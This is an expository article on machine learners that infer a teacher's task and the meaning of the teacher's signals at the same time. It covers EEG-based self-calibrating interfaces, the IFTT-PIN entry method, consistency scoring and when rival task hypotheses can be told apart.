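# Learning a task jointly with the unknown meaning of a teacher's signals

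## What is the problem, and why does it look circular?

In interactive machine learning, a machine learns a task from a person while the two work together. The person, or teacher, watches what the machine does and sends it signals, such as words, gestures, button presses, and sometimes brain activity. In most such systems, an engineer fixes the meaning of every signal or trains a program to translate the signals before the teaching starts. Joint learning of task and meaning skips both steps. The machine, or learner, starts with no information about which task the teacher has in mind or what the signals mean, and it has to learn both from the same interaction.

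*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) describes a small case of this problem. Eight people each watched a screen showing a five-by-five grid with a green cursor and a red goal square. About every three seconds, the cursor moved one square up, down, left or right, or displayed rings to signal that it had reached the goal. The participants only had to judge silently whether each action was correct. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity of the brain. When people see an outcome that conflicts with what they expected, their EEG shows a characteristic response within a second, called the error-related potential.

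The program that moved the cursor had no access to the position of the red square. After each action, it received 57 numbers computed from the EEG, but no label showing whether they meant "correct" or "incorrect".

The same situation arises with speech. *An intriguing AI paradigm* (Grizou, 2019) describes a robot that moves cubes while a person, who has a certain arrangement in mind, comments aloud on each move. The person might say "yes" and "no", or use "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect. The robot receives the sound but isn't told what it means.

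### Each unknown needs the other

Either half of the problem is manageable alone. Suppose the program could already read the EEG. If the cursor moves right and the signal means "incorrect", goals further to the right become less likely. Enough readings, even unreliable ones, will identify the goal square. If the program instead knew that the red square was the goal but could not read the EEG, it could label the signals. When the cursor moves towards the red square, the 57 numbers that follow are an example of "correct". A few hundred examples labelled this way are enough to train a decoder, a model that turns a signal into its meaning.

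If the learner knows neither the task nor what the signals mean, neither procedure can start. When the cursor moves right and the teacher sends a signal, the goal may be to the right and the signal may mean "correct", or the goal may be to the left and the signal may mean "incorrect". Repeating the move produces a similar signal, which doesn't help the learner tell which is true. Grizou compares the learner to someone who knows neither chess nor French and has to learn chess from a teacher who speaks only French.

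### The usual ways out, and what they cost

A fixed vocabulary is one way to avoid the circle. The button marked 1 on a remote control selects channel 1 because an engineer programmed it to. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) presents a public demonstration of what a vocabulary contributes. A vault opens with a four-digit code, and its screen highlights some digits in yellow and others in grey. At the easy level, the user presses a yellow button if the digit in mind is yellow and a grey one otherwise, and the vault's software finds the digit by elimination. At a harder level, the buttons have no colours. The user decides privately which buttons mean yellow, and the software has to find the code without that information.

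In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) see two drawbacks in vocabularies that designers write by hand. Defining the signals for a new task takes programming skill that most users lack, and a fixed set keeps teachers from using the signals they prefer. *Robot Learning from Unlabelled Teaching Signals* makes the second point about robots in homes and schools, whose users differ in their languages, words and interjections. Designers can hardly define some signals by hand at all. For example, no engineer can write a rule that picks out an error-related potential in a particular person's EEG.

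The standard answer for those signals is calibration, a session in which the experimenter records signals whose meanings are known. In brain-computer interfaces, the user typically performs mental tasks on instruction, so the intention behind each recording is known, and the session takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to the EU's research database CORDIS. Calibration takes longer for error-related potentials. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) reports 30 to 40 minutes, after which a decoder classifies about 80% of signals correctly. During calibration, the participant watches and judges a device without controlling it. Experimenters usually hold the device's error rate at around 20 to 30%, according to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022).

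The 30 to 40 minutes reflect laboratory practice, and it is less clear how much of that time is necessary. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014; BCI stands for brain-computer interface), put the usual requirement at 300 to 600 examples per person. Three of the eight participants in the 2015 grid experiment had earlier completed a standard calibration, which took 417 examples on average. But when Iturrate and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from all eight, they found that a decoder trained on labelled examples stopped improving after about 200 on average (range 82 to 300). At the experiment's pace of 500 actions in about 50 minutes, including rests, 200 examples take about 20 minutes. However, the decoders levelled off at only 68% accuracy, and the analysis allowed at most 300 examples, so the slowest participant might have gained from more.

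The larger problem may be that one calibration session is not enough, because EEG varies between people and tasks and drifts over time. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* (2022) notes that calibration data become outdated as the electrodes' electrical contact changes and users get tired. Iturrate and colleagues add that the need for calibration prevents devices from working out of the box and makes hospital use more expensive.

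Calibration can still be a reasonable choice. People are used to being told how to operate a machine, and in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* Grizou and colleagues leave open whether users want to choose their own signals, whether doing so would make them more efficient, and when a calibration session is the better option.

### Notation

At each step the learner is in a state *s* (in the grid, the square where the cursor stands), takes an action *a*, and receives a signal *e*, which is a list of numbers. After M steps its entire data are the triples

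D = {(s₁, a₁, e₁), (s₂, a₂, e₂), …, (s_M, a_M, e_M)}.

No triple contains the meaning of its signal, and no triple contains a measure of success.

The task hypotheses ξ₁, …, ξ_T are the tasks the teacher might want done. The grid has 25, one for each square that could be the goal. A reward is a number that expresses how good an outcome is, and rewards can encode a task. In the grid, the reward is positive at the goal square and zero everywhere else. A policy π is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The learner has a model of how its actions change the state, so it can compute the best policy for every task hypothesis without the teacher's help.

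The possible meanings, also called labels, are l₁, …, l_L. The grid has two, "correct" and "wrong". The decoder, with parameters θ, assigns probabilities to the possible meanings of a signal. The learner tries to find the pair (ξ, θ) that is true of this teacher.

Here p(l | s, a, ξ) is the probability that a teacher with task ξ would want to convey label *l* about action *a* in state *s*, and p(e | l, θ) is the probability of signal *e* when the teacher conveys *l*. The data never include the labels. If the learner knows θ, it can infer the labels from the signals, and the task from the labels. If it knows ξ, it can infer the labels from the states and actions, and then train θ on the pairs of signal and label. The problem looks circular because learning either θ or ξ requires labels, which the learner would have to infer using the other.

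### The assumption that opens the circle

Without some restriction on the teacher, the problem has no solution. Twenty signals, each with two possible meanings, can be labelled in 2²⁰ ways, about a million. For each of the 25 goals, a careful teacher would have produced one particular labelling. If the same signal can change meaning from one minute to the next, every goal fits every history perfectly.

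The solution is to assume that the teacher is consistent. For Grizou, this means that the person is trying to guide the machine towards one goal and uses the same signal to mean the same thing. A wrong goal will then usually imply labels that give opposite meanings to similar signals. Self-calibrating interfaces choose among tasks by measuring this inconsistency.

Both parts need some care. Aiming at one task does not mean judging every action correctly. The two 2014 papers allow for slips by setting

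p(correct | s, a, ξ) = 1 − α if *a* is the best action for task ξ, and α otherwise,

with α = 0.1, so that the model teacher misjudges one action in ten. A change of mind is more serious than a slip. In the 2015 experiment the participants could not switch to a new goal while the cursor was still looking for the old one, and Iturrate and colleagues expect that a switch would delay the answer and corrupt the labels.

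"The same signal" must also be read loosely, because two EEG recordings never match number for number. The learner has to assume that *similar* signals share a meaning. If the decoder could be any function, it could memorise the labels that a wrong goal implies, and assuming a steady teacher wouldn't rule out any goal. The 2014 papers build in similarity by modelling the signals for each meaning as a normal distribution with its own centre and spread. So the assumption of a steady teacher always comes with an assumption about how the signals are distributed, which can fail even when the teacher is perfectly steady.

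The learner also assumes that the true task is on its list and that it has the right set of possible meanings. If the teacher wants a task that isn't on the list, the learner can't find the right answer.

### Judging an action and naming one

The signals so far have been evaluative, meaning that they evaluate something the learner has just done. A teacher can also give instructions, such as "go left". Najar and Chetouani use time to distinguish feedback about past actions from guidance about future ones. Some signals combine the two, such as a correction, which indicates both that the learner's last action was wrong and which action would have been right.

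The distinction between evaluative signals and instructions matters to a learner that cannot yet read either. The meaning of an evaluative signal depends on the learner's action, so the learner can influence what it hears by choosing what to do. The meaning of an instruction depends on the state and the task, so the teacher would say "go left" in a given square whatever the learner had just done. Once the learner can read the signals, an instruction also carries more information, because "go left" identifies the correct action while "wrong" rules out only one of five.

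However, instructions have more meanings to tell apart. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou and colleagues point out that a larger set of labels takes more examples to learn, so they think it sensible to keep the set small in brain-computer interfaces. Grizou's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* (2014), covers both kinds, with speech for a robot and EEG for a navigation task.

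### Two lines of work

Research on self-calibrating interfaces began in 2011 with *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer. Their system estimated the task and the teacher's way of giving feedback together, but it started with some signs it could already interpret and used them to learn new ones. In 2013, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer removed the known signs, using spoken words and a simulated robot task. The brain-signal papers followed in 2014 and 2015. Later demonstrations returned to simpler equipment. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) lets readers enter a PIN with buttons, points on a map, sketches or spoken words whose meanings they choose themselves. This area of research has stayed small, and Grizou's *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning* (2023) still described it as not fully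 explored.

Xie, Langford and colleagues introduced interaction-grounded learning in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021). Their examples include a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals and a smart speaker that learns its owner's particular ways of showing pleasure or annoyance. In each round the learner observes a context, takes an action and receives a feedback vector. The feedback reflects a latent reward, which is 1 if the action was good and 0 if it was not, but the learner never sees this reward. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) notes that if the learner did see it, the problem would be a contextual bandit, a well-studied problem in which the learner finds out how good its chosen action was, but only that action.

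The two lines use different symbols for closely related things:

| | Self-calibrating interfaces | Interaction-grounded learning |
|---|---|---|
| Observed before acting | state *s*, which past actions helped to bring about | context *x*, drawn afresh each round |
| Observed after acting | signal *e* | feedback vector *y* |
| What the teacher wants | one task ξ from a list | actions with a high latent reward *r* |
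| What a signal conveys | a label *l*, such as "correct" or "go left" | the reward *r*, 0 or 1 |
| Decoder | θ, from signal to label | ψ, from feedback to reward |
| Policy | computed for each task on the list | learned from the data |

Self-calibrating interfaces and interaction-grounded learning differ most in what they assume the learner already has. A self-calibrating interface needs the list of tasks and enough knowledge of its world to plan for each one. With these, it can work with a few dozen to a few hundred signals from a single person. Interaction-grounded learning replaces the list with statistical conditions. Xie and colleagues assume, among other things, that random actions seldom earn the reward and that the feedback depends only on the reward, not on the context or action. This suits a smart speaker, because nobody could list everything its owner might ask for. But the learner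 cannot check these conditions directly, because its data never include the reward.

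## How can a learner score a task without knowing the signals?

A self-calibrating interface scores each task on its list by how consistently the teacher would have used the signals if that task were the true one. Under that assumption, it works out what a careful teacher would have meant by each signal so far and labels the signal with that meaning. Only the labels differ from task to task. The interface chooses the task whose labels fit the signals best, and those labels also give it a decoder.

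*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* describes this as running one calibration per hypothesis in parallel. The learner keeps the calibration that works.

### A worked example with two buttons

Suppose a user has one of the digits 1 to 4 in mind. In each of three rounds, a screen shows two of the digits in yellow and two in grey, and the user presses button A or button B to report the colour of their digit. One button means yellow and the other means grey, but only the user knows which. The user presses A in every round.

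| Round | Yellow digits | Grey digits | A means, if the digit is 1 | if it is 2 | if it is 3 | if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | yellow | yellow | grey | grey |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | yellow | grey | yellow | grey |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | yellow | grey | grey | yellow |

After round 1, every digit is still possible. A means yellow if the digit is 1 or 2, and grey if it is 3 or 4. In round 2, a user thinking of 2 would have pressed A for grey after pressing it for yellow, and a user thinking of 3 would have pressed it for yellow after pressing it for grey. Either user would be using one button for two colours, so the learner discards 2 and 3.

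After two rounds, digits 1 and 4 are both still possible, with A meaning yellow if the digit is 1 and grey if it is 4. The two digits had opposite colours in each of those rounds, so any presses that fit one also fit the other with the colours swapped. In round 3 they have the same colour. If the digit were 4, A would now mean yellow after meaning grey twice, so the digit must be 1 and A must mean yellow.

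A learner that knew from the start that A meant yellow would have finished after round 2, one press sooner. Four digits and two ways of assigning the colours make eight possible explanations. Each press halves that number, so three presses leave one explanation. A learner that knows the buttons starts with four explanations and needs two presses.

The example also shows that one wrong press can make the strict version of the rule choose the wrong digit. Suppose the user wants digit 1 and uses A for yellow, but presses B by mistake in round 2. The history is then A, B, A, which fits digit 3 perfectly, with A meaning grey and B meaning yellow. Three presses can make eight different histories, and each fits exactly one of the eight explanations. Any single mistake therefore produces a history that fits a wrong digit perfectly, and only further rounds could reveal the mistake.

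### Nine buttons and a real PIN

*IFTT-PIN* (2022), short for "If This Then PIN", applies this rule to PIN entry. It builds on a method that Roth and colleagues published in 2004, in which the screen splits the digits into two colours, such as black and white, and the user presses the button that matches the colour of the correct digit. With coloured buttons, the software needs three or four presses to find one of ten digits, or 12 to 16 for a four-digit PIN. IFTT-PIN lets the user choose the buttons' colours.

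McConkey, Ayranci and colleagues (2024), in *IFTT-PIN*, describe and test a version with yellow and grey digits and nine black buttons. A user might decide that the top three buttons are yellow and the rest grey. There are 2⁹ − 2 = 510 such patterns, since each colour needs at least one button. Together with ten digits, that makes 5,100 pairs of digit and pattern, but the software doesn't have to go through the pairs. It keeps ten histories, one for each digit. In the history for digit *d*, it records under each button *b* the colours that *d* had when the user pressed *b*. If H(d, b) is the set of these colours, digit *d* remains possible as long as

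|H(d, b)| ≤ 1 for every button *b*,

which means that no button has stood for two colours. The software stops when only one digit meets this condition. Grizou gives this saving as a reason for scoring tasks one by one. Listing every pair of task and signal meaning would lead to a combinatorial explosion, and the problem is worst when the signals are continuous.

The first press of any button can't rule out a digit, because the button has stood for only one colour so far. Elimination can start only when the user presses a button again. McConkey and colleagues illustrate this with a history of eight clicks, considering only the digits 0 to 3. By the fourth click, the user has pressed the middle button twice, which rules out 0 and 2 because each would require the button to stand for two colours. Digits 1 and 3 imply different colours for that button, but both survive because each implies the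 same colour for both presses. By the eighth click, the user's presses of the top-left button have also ruled out 1. A user who pressed a new button every time could make nine clicks without eliminating any digit. Many participants in the study began by using all nine buttons, but by the last session most used only two or three. McConkey and colleagues think the participants wanted to be faster.

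Entering the first digit calibrates the device, because the software can then determine and display the colour of every button the user pressed. For the next digit, it uses Roth's method for those buttons and applies the consistency test only to the buttons that are still black.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 24 tried IFTT-PIN on three days spread over three weeks. Entering a PIN took 38 seconds on average, compared with 24 for Roth's method and 1.4 for an ordinary keypad. They entered 3.76% of PINs wrongly, which was not significantly different from the error rates for the other two methods. Their speed rose from 6.3 digits a minute on the first day to 7.9 on day 21. On a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is about average, IFTT-PIN scored 58 in the last session and Roth's method scored 80.

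It is hard to tell how much of the 14-second difference from Roth's method comes from the unknown colours. The nine-button layout, which replaced Roth's two buttons, also confused users, and every participant tried the methods in the same order, with IFTT-PIN last.

The software also doesn't account for mistakes. One wrong press can permanently eliminate the right digit, and McConkey and colleagues' pseudocode has no step for when every digit has been eliminated. They suggest adding an undo button.

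The consistency test uses no private information, so anyone who can see the digit colours and the presses has the same data as the software. McConkey and colleagues showed participants videos of someone entering PINs and asked them to work out the numbers. Most participants used a pencil-and-paper version of the same method. They listed the digits in each colour for every click, then looked for a digit that had the same colour whenever the user pressed a certain button. Seven people who had an hour for the task managed 0.12 digits a minute, compared with 1.03 when the buttons had known colours. Grizou had earlier turned the same puzzle into a public game, the Open Vault Challenge, where players could watch him enter the code as often as they liked.

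### From buttons to spoken words

When the signals are sounds, the learner has to measure how consistently similar signals share a label. It can't look for one signal that has had two meanings, because no two recordings match exactly.

*Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* measures consistency by a classifier's accuracy, using points on a map, sketches and spoken words as signals. For each digit, the software labels all past signals as that digit implies and trains a classifier to predict the labels. Suppose the user clicks on the left half of the map for yellow and the right half for grey. Under the true digit, the yellow and grey labels lie on different sides and a classifier separates them easily, whereas under a wrong digit both colours appear on both sides and the classifier is much less accurate.

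In consistency scoring, each task hypothesis implies a way to group the signals, and the learner uses the signals to check that grouping. Clustering, by contrast, groups signals by similarity alone. It might find two groups of sounds, but it wouldn't show which group meant yellow. It could also pick up a difference unrelated to the task, such as how loud the voice is.

Before the PIN demonstrations, *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013) applied the idea to the robot that arranges cubes while its teacher comments aloud. Each comment may be a judgment of the robot's last action as good or bad, or an instruction such as "go left".

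If the teacher's words are judgements, the learner labels a word "correct" when the robot's action was a good step towards the supposed arrangement, and "incorrect" otherwise. If they are instructions, the label is the action that the supposed arrangement calls for at that moment. Either way, each possible arrangement produces its own set of word-label pairs. According to the thesis *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, the arrangement the teacher wants is the one that best explains the history.

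Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer simulated the robot's task on a computer and used recorded words as the signals. The learner worked out the task and the meanings of the words together, even though the signals were noisy. It could then label every past word with its inferred meaning and train an ordinary decoder on these labelled words, which made the second task much faster to learn. When the robot knew some of the words from the start, adding words it didn't know still improved its learning.

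The words were recordings, so no teacher could raise their voice or switch to other words when the robot got something wrong. The study therefore shows that the inference works on real speech sounds, but not that it works in conversation. Grizou notes in his later summary that the results also depended on the type of classifier used to measure consistency.

### A score for overlapping signals

Brain signals are harder to interpret than words because the recordings for "correct" and "wrong" overlap so much that even a well-trained decoder often misreads them. A wrong task may therefore look only slightly less consistent than the true one. Grizou and colleagues developed a score for this situation in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*.

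They start from the easy case, in which the learner already has a decoder θ. After action *a* in state *s* and signal *e*, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each task ξ:

p(ξ | e, s, a, θ) ∝ p(ξ) · Σ_l p(e | l, θ) · p(l | s, a, ξ).

The sum runs over the possible labels, here "correct" and "wrong". The last factor is the probability that a teacher with task ξ means *l*, and the factor before it is the probability that this meaning produces the signal. The learner repeats the calculation after every step and uses the latest result as the new p(ξ).

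The natural extension for a learner without a decoder is to compute the probability of every pair of task and decoder. That calculation has no closed-form solution, even when each label's signals follow a normal distribution. Any signal could belong to either label, so the exact expression for M signals has 2^M terms.

Choosing the task and decoder that make the data most likely takes less computation. Grizou and colleagues explain that this is prone to fail because tasks often share most of their labels. In a grid, for example, the best routes to two neighbouring squares are almost the same, so nearly every move is right for both or wrong for both. And when the signals overlap, different tasks produce nearly the same decoder. They also tried averaging over all possible decoders, which makes the likelihood depend only on how widely the signals in each labelled group spread. In tests with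 artificial and EEG data, the spread was not enough to recover the right task when the groups overlapped.

A wrong task can change the spread within each group very little. Suppose each signal is a single number and the centres for "correct" and "wrong" are one standard deviation apart, so that the best possible decoder is right about 69% of the time. If a wrong task puts one signal in ten into the wrong group, the variance within each group rises only from 1 to 1.09.

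Grizou and colleagues therefore score a task by prediction. If the labels are right, a decoder trained on most of the signals should be able to predict the label of one it has not seen. For a task hypothesis ξ and a signal eᵢ, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Set eᵢ aside and label all the other signals as ξ implies.
2. Fit one normal distribution to the signals labelled "correct" and another to those labelled "wrong". Together they form the decoder θ₋ᵢ, where the subscript means "trained without signal *i*".
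3. Estimate how reliable this decoder is. A confusion matrix holds the result: for each label *l* that ξ implies, it gives the probability that the decoder outputs the label l_c.
4. Calculate how likely eᵢ is, given what ξ implies about action aᵢ and given the decoder's reliability.

Multiplying the results for all M signals gives what the researchers call a pseudo-likelihood:

P(D | ξ, θ) ≈ ∏ᵢ Σ_{l_c} Σ_l p(eᵢ | l_c, θ₋ᵢ) · p(l_c | l, θ₋ᵢ) · p(l | sᵢ, aᵢ, ξ).

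The learner tests its decoder on each signal after training it on the others, because a decoder fits its training signals whether or not their labels are right. With 30 numbers per signal and a few dozen signals, even a wrong task could look consistent if the learner tested the decoder on its training data.

The middle factor, from the confusion matrix, controls how much a signal counts. Suppose the decoder gives a signal a probability density of 0.30 under "correct" and 0.05 under "wrong". If the decoder is perfectly reliable and the task implies "correct" with probability 0.9, the signal contributes 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275 to the product. If the task instead implies "wrong" with probability 0.9, the signal contributes 0.075, so a match contributes almost four times as much as a mismatch. With a decoder that is right 80% of the time, the values are 0.235 and 0.115, a ratio of about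 two to one. At 50%, both are 0.175, so the signal no longer counts for or against the task.

Wrong tasks mix up the signals' labels, so they tend to produce decoders whose two distributions largely overlap. Each signal then contributes a middling value. The true task gets mostly high values and a few low ones, and its product over many signals is larger.

A normal distribution over 30 numbers has 465 separate variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen signals. Grizou and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern. They also replace the fitted normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. The formula for the t distribution needs more signals than there are numbers in each signal. For signals of *d* numbers, the learner starts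 scoring after *d* + 10 steps, or 12 steps for two numbers and 40 for thirty.

### When to decide, and what to keep

The learner must also decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. For each task ξ_t, Grizou and colleagues compare its pseudo-likelihood with that of every other task and keep the least favourable result:

W(ξ_t) = min over x ≠ t of P(D | ξ_t, θ) / [P(D | ξ_t, θ) + P(D | ξ_x, θ)].

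The learner accepts a task when W exceeds 0.9, so the top task's score must be more than nine times the next highest. This does not make the answer 90% certain, because with 25 tasks, one could score nine times as much as each of the other 24 and still have only 9/33, or 27%, of the total score. Usually most of the other tasks will score much lower than that. But the pseudo-likelihood is an approximation, so only experiments can show how often a threshold of 0.9 leads to mistakes.

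Once the learner has accepted a goal, it moves there, and the teacher chooses a new one. The learner resets the scores of all tasks but keeps the signals. Since it now believes it knows what the teacher wanted, it can label every past signal and use those labels under every hypothesis about the next task. The hypotheses then differ only in how they label new signals. Because the earlier signals have largely settled the decoder, a wrong hypothesis produces labels that don't fit it and fails sooner.

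In the 2013 robot study, the learner had changed methods at this point and used one fixed decoder for all later tasks. Grizou and colleagues kept the same scoring method throughout and continued to update each hypothesis's decoder with every new signal. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* also passes labels on without freezing the decoder.

Reusing labels is risky if the learner got the first task wrong. It then gives every hypothesis the same false labels, and it has no measure of its own success that would reveal the error.

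### Signal quality matters more than signal size

Grizou and colleagues tested the method in simulation before applying it to brain data. The learner moved through a five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals, like the one in the 2015 experiment. It chose moves that would help tell the hypotheses apart and received an artificial signal for "correct" or "wrong" after each one.

Each artificial dataset held 1,000 signals per meaning, drawn from two normal distributions. The researchers varied the number of values in a signal (2, 5, 10 or 30) and the overlap between the two meanings. They measured overlap by the accuracy an ordinary decoder would reach if it knew the labels, which ranged from barely above 50% (chance) to nearly 100%. They ran each simulation 100 times with different datasets, for at most 500 steps per run.

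The number of values per signal only slightly affected how soon the learner found its first goal, while the overlap had a large effect. On datasets where a trained decoder would reach less than 60% accuracy, the learner could not settle on a goal within 500 steps. On datasets where the decoder would exceed 90%, the learner completed more than 30 tasks on average in 500 steps, or fewer than 17 steps per task, including the walk to the goal.

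The decoder's accuracy strongly affects how well a learner can tell the true goal from a wrong one. Suppose the two goals imply different labels for one signal in ten. After 500 signals, only about 50 can help show which goal is right. A decoder with 93% accuracy will match the true goal's labels on about 46 of those 50, while one with 55% accuracy will match 27 or 28, which a coin toss often does as well. The size of the signal affects this comparison only through the decoder's accuracy, although larger signals also delay the start of scoring.

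The first task the learner settled on was almost always the right one. Grizou and colleagues counted nine wrong estimates in all the simulated experiments, five with datasets of 70 to 80% accuracy and four with datasets of 80 to 90%. With the poorest signals, the learner made no wrong estimates because it never reached the threshold. Poor signals would therefore give a person using such a device a long wait more often than a wrong result, which is preferable if the person is willing to wait.

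These simulations favoured the method because the artificial signals came from normal distributions, as the decoder assumes, and those distributions stayed the same for the whole session. Real signals may not be normally distributed, and Grizou and colleagues point out that people may change how they signal when they think a robot has misunderstood them.

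## When do two explanations fit equally well?

A learner that scores tasks by consistency can still fail to identify the right task, because a wrong task paired with a wrong decoder sometimes fits the teacher's signals as well as the correct pair does. More signals will break some of these ties. Others remain until the learner takes different actions, and a few remain no matter which actions it takes.

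A task ξ and a decoder θ together predict how likely each signal *e* is after action *a* in state *s*:

p(e | s, a, ξ, θ) = Σ_l p(e | l, θ) · p(l | s, a, ξ).

Two task-decoder pairs are indistinguishable if each signal has the same probability under both pairs, for every action the learner can take in every state it can reach. The teacher's task is identifiable if every pair with a different task can be distinguished from the true pair. In principle, the learner can then identify the task with enough data.

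Suppose a teacher's signals have only two meanings, "correct" and "wrong", that each meaning produces a different distribution of signals, and that the true task gives the teacher reason to send both. A rival task, which also labels each action correct or wrong, can fit as well as the true task only if all the actions it gives the same label produce the same distribution of signals. It must therefore either give every action the label it has in the true task or give every action the opposite label. In the first case, both tasks call for the same behaviour, so confusing them does little harm. In the second, the rival fits equally well if its decoder also swaps the two meanings.

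To tell two tasks apart, the learner therefore needs some actions on which their labels agree and some on which they differ. In the four-digit example, digits 1 and 4 fit equally well until they had the same colour in a round.

The same reasoning applies to instructions. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames* gives the example of a visitor to a labyrinth who knows the route to every door but may open only one. An old man who knows where the treasure is gives directions at each junction in a foreign language. If the labyrinth is symmetrical, the visitor can swap the words for "left" and "right" and reach the mirror-image door without finding a contradiction. A junction where both doors require a left turn would show which word means "left".

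### The T-shaped world

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou and colleagues use a small example to show how the learner's own actions can create or remove a tie. The world has seven squares arranged in a T. The learner can move left, right, up and down, and it knows that the teacher wants it to reach one of the two ends of the bar, G1 on the left or G2 on the right. After each move, the teacher sends a signal of two numbers, which the learner can plot as a point on a plane. The teacher wants G1, and points for "correct" fall on the right side of the plane and points for "wrong" on the left, but the learner doesn't know either fact.

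| Move | Label if the goal is G1 | Label if the goal is G2 | Where the signal falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in the bar | correct | wrong | right side |
| Right, in the bar | wrong | correct | left side |
| Up, in the trunk | correct | correct | right side |
| Down, in the trunk | wrong | wrong | left side |

Suppose the learner only moves left and right in the bar. Under G1, all the points on the right side are labelled "correct" and all those on the left "wrong". Under G2, the labels are reversed. Both labellings separate the points perfectly, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

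If the learner only moves up and down in the trunk, the two goals imply identical labels. The learner can now find out what the signals mean, because points on the right side mean "correct" under either goal. But it gets no information about which goal the teacher wants.

The two explanations no longer fit equally well once the learner uses both kinds of move. Say the learner makes each of the four moves ten times. Under G1, the 20 points on the right side all mean "correct". Under G2, ten of them mean "wrong", because they followed moves to the left, and the other ten mean "correct", because they followed moves up the trunk. The left side is just as mixed. A decoder trained on G2's labels can do no better than guessing, so the learner can conclude that the goal is G1 and that the right side means "correct".

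The trunk is convenient because both goals imply the same labels there. Grizou and colleagues note that most worlds, including their five-by-five grid, have no action whose label is the same under every hypothesis. In such worlds, the learner can't learn the signals first and the task afterwards.

### Mirror images

If the T had no trunk, the learner could never find the goal. *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* includes this case as a corridor of seven squares where the learner can only move left or right. Every move towards one end is a move away from the other, so the two ends imply opposite labels for every action. Grizou and colleagues state that their method can't separate fully symmetrical hypotheses like these. By the definition above, no method could separate them from the signals alone.

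One remedy is to change the list of tasks or the set of actions, for instance by adding a "stop" action that is valid only at the goal. Stopping in the middle of the corridor is wrong whichever end the teacher wants, so, like a move in the trunk of the T, it is judged the same way under both hypotheses. The learner therefore knows that the signal it receives for stopping there means "wrong" and can compare it with the signals that followed its moves.

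The goal-reached action in the 2015 grid experiment works in the same way. The grid allows 80 moves from one square to the next, and the cursor can also display its goal-reached rings in any of the 25 squares. If every step towards the goal counts as correct, the number of actions on which two goals agree depends strongly on where they are:

| Pair of goals | Moves with the same label | Moves with opposite labels | Goal-reached actions with the same label | Goal-reached actions with opposite labels |
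|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite corners | 0 | 80 | 23 | 2 |
| Two corners on one side | 40 | 40 | 23 | 2 |
| Two neighbouring squares | 70 | 10 | 23 | 2 |

Without the goal-reached action, opposite corners could not be told apart, just like the two ends of the corridor. Two corners on the same side are like the T, because moves along that side have opposite labels and moves at right angles to it have the same label.

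### Ties that come from too little evidence

Neighbouring squares have the reverse problem, because their labels differ for only 12 of the 105 actions. Most of the learner's actions therefore give no evidence about which of the two is the goal. The pair is identifiable, but a learner that wanders the whole grid will need many steps to tell them apart. It could do so faster by going to the two columns or rows where the labels differ.

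Overlap between the signals for "correct" and "wrong" further increases the number of signals needed, but the task remains identifiable as long as the two distributions differ. If they are the same, no task is identifiable. In practice, the learner runs out of time well before the distributions become identical, as it did in the simulations where even a trained decoder would have been less than 60% accurate.

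When the teacher's task is missing from the list, the learner can fail in a different way and may settle on a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose the teacher in the T-shaped world wants the learner to go to the foot of the trunk, but the learner considers only G1 and G2. In the trunk and the left arm of the bar, every step towards the foot is a step away from G1. If the learner stays in those squares, G1 fits all the signals with their meanings swapped, and G2 does not. The learner then goes to G1 and uses the inverted decoder in the next task. Only moves in the right arm would have revealed the conflict.

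In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues explain that a fixed minimum score for accepting a task would be meaningless, because people differ in how well a decoder can separate their signals. If even the best task scores low, the list of tasks may be incomplete, or the person's signals may be hard to read. Both 2014 papers therefore compare the tasks only with one another.

### Tasks that look easy to predict

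Consistency scores can also favour an incorrect task because most of its labels are the same. Suppose an incorrect task labels 95 of the last 100 actions "wrong". A classifier that always outputs "wrong" is then 95% accurate without using the signals. If the teacher's signals are only clear enough for a good decoder to reach 80% accuracy on the true task, a learner that compares raw accuracies will prefer the incorrect one.

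In practice, one label is often more common than the other. Iturrate and colleagues report that in the 2015 grid experiment, about 80% of the cursor's actions were wrong when it behaved almost randomly, and fewer than 10% when it was close to optimal.

Neither of the two 2014 scores directly rewards this shortcut. If the decoder always outputs "wrong", the confusion matrix in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* shows that it never recognises "correct". The score then depends only on how well a single distribution describes all the signals. Two distributions will describe them better if the true meanings produce different signals.

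*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient ρ, which measures the overlap between two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. At each step the learner calculates 1 − ρ for every task and multiplies each task's results over time. The formula doesn't include the number of signals in each group, so a task doesn't score higher just because one label is very common.

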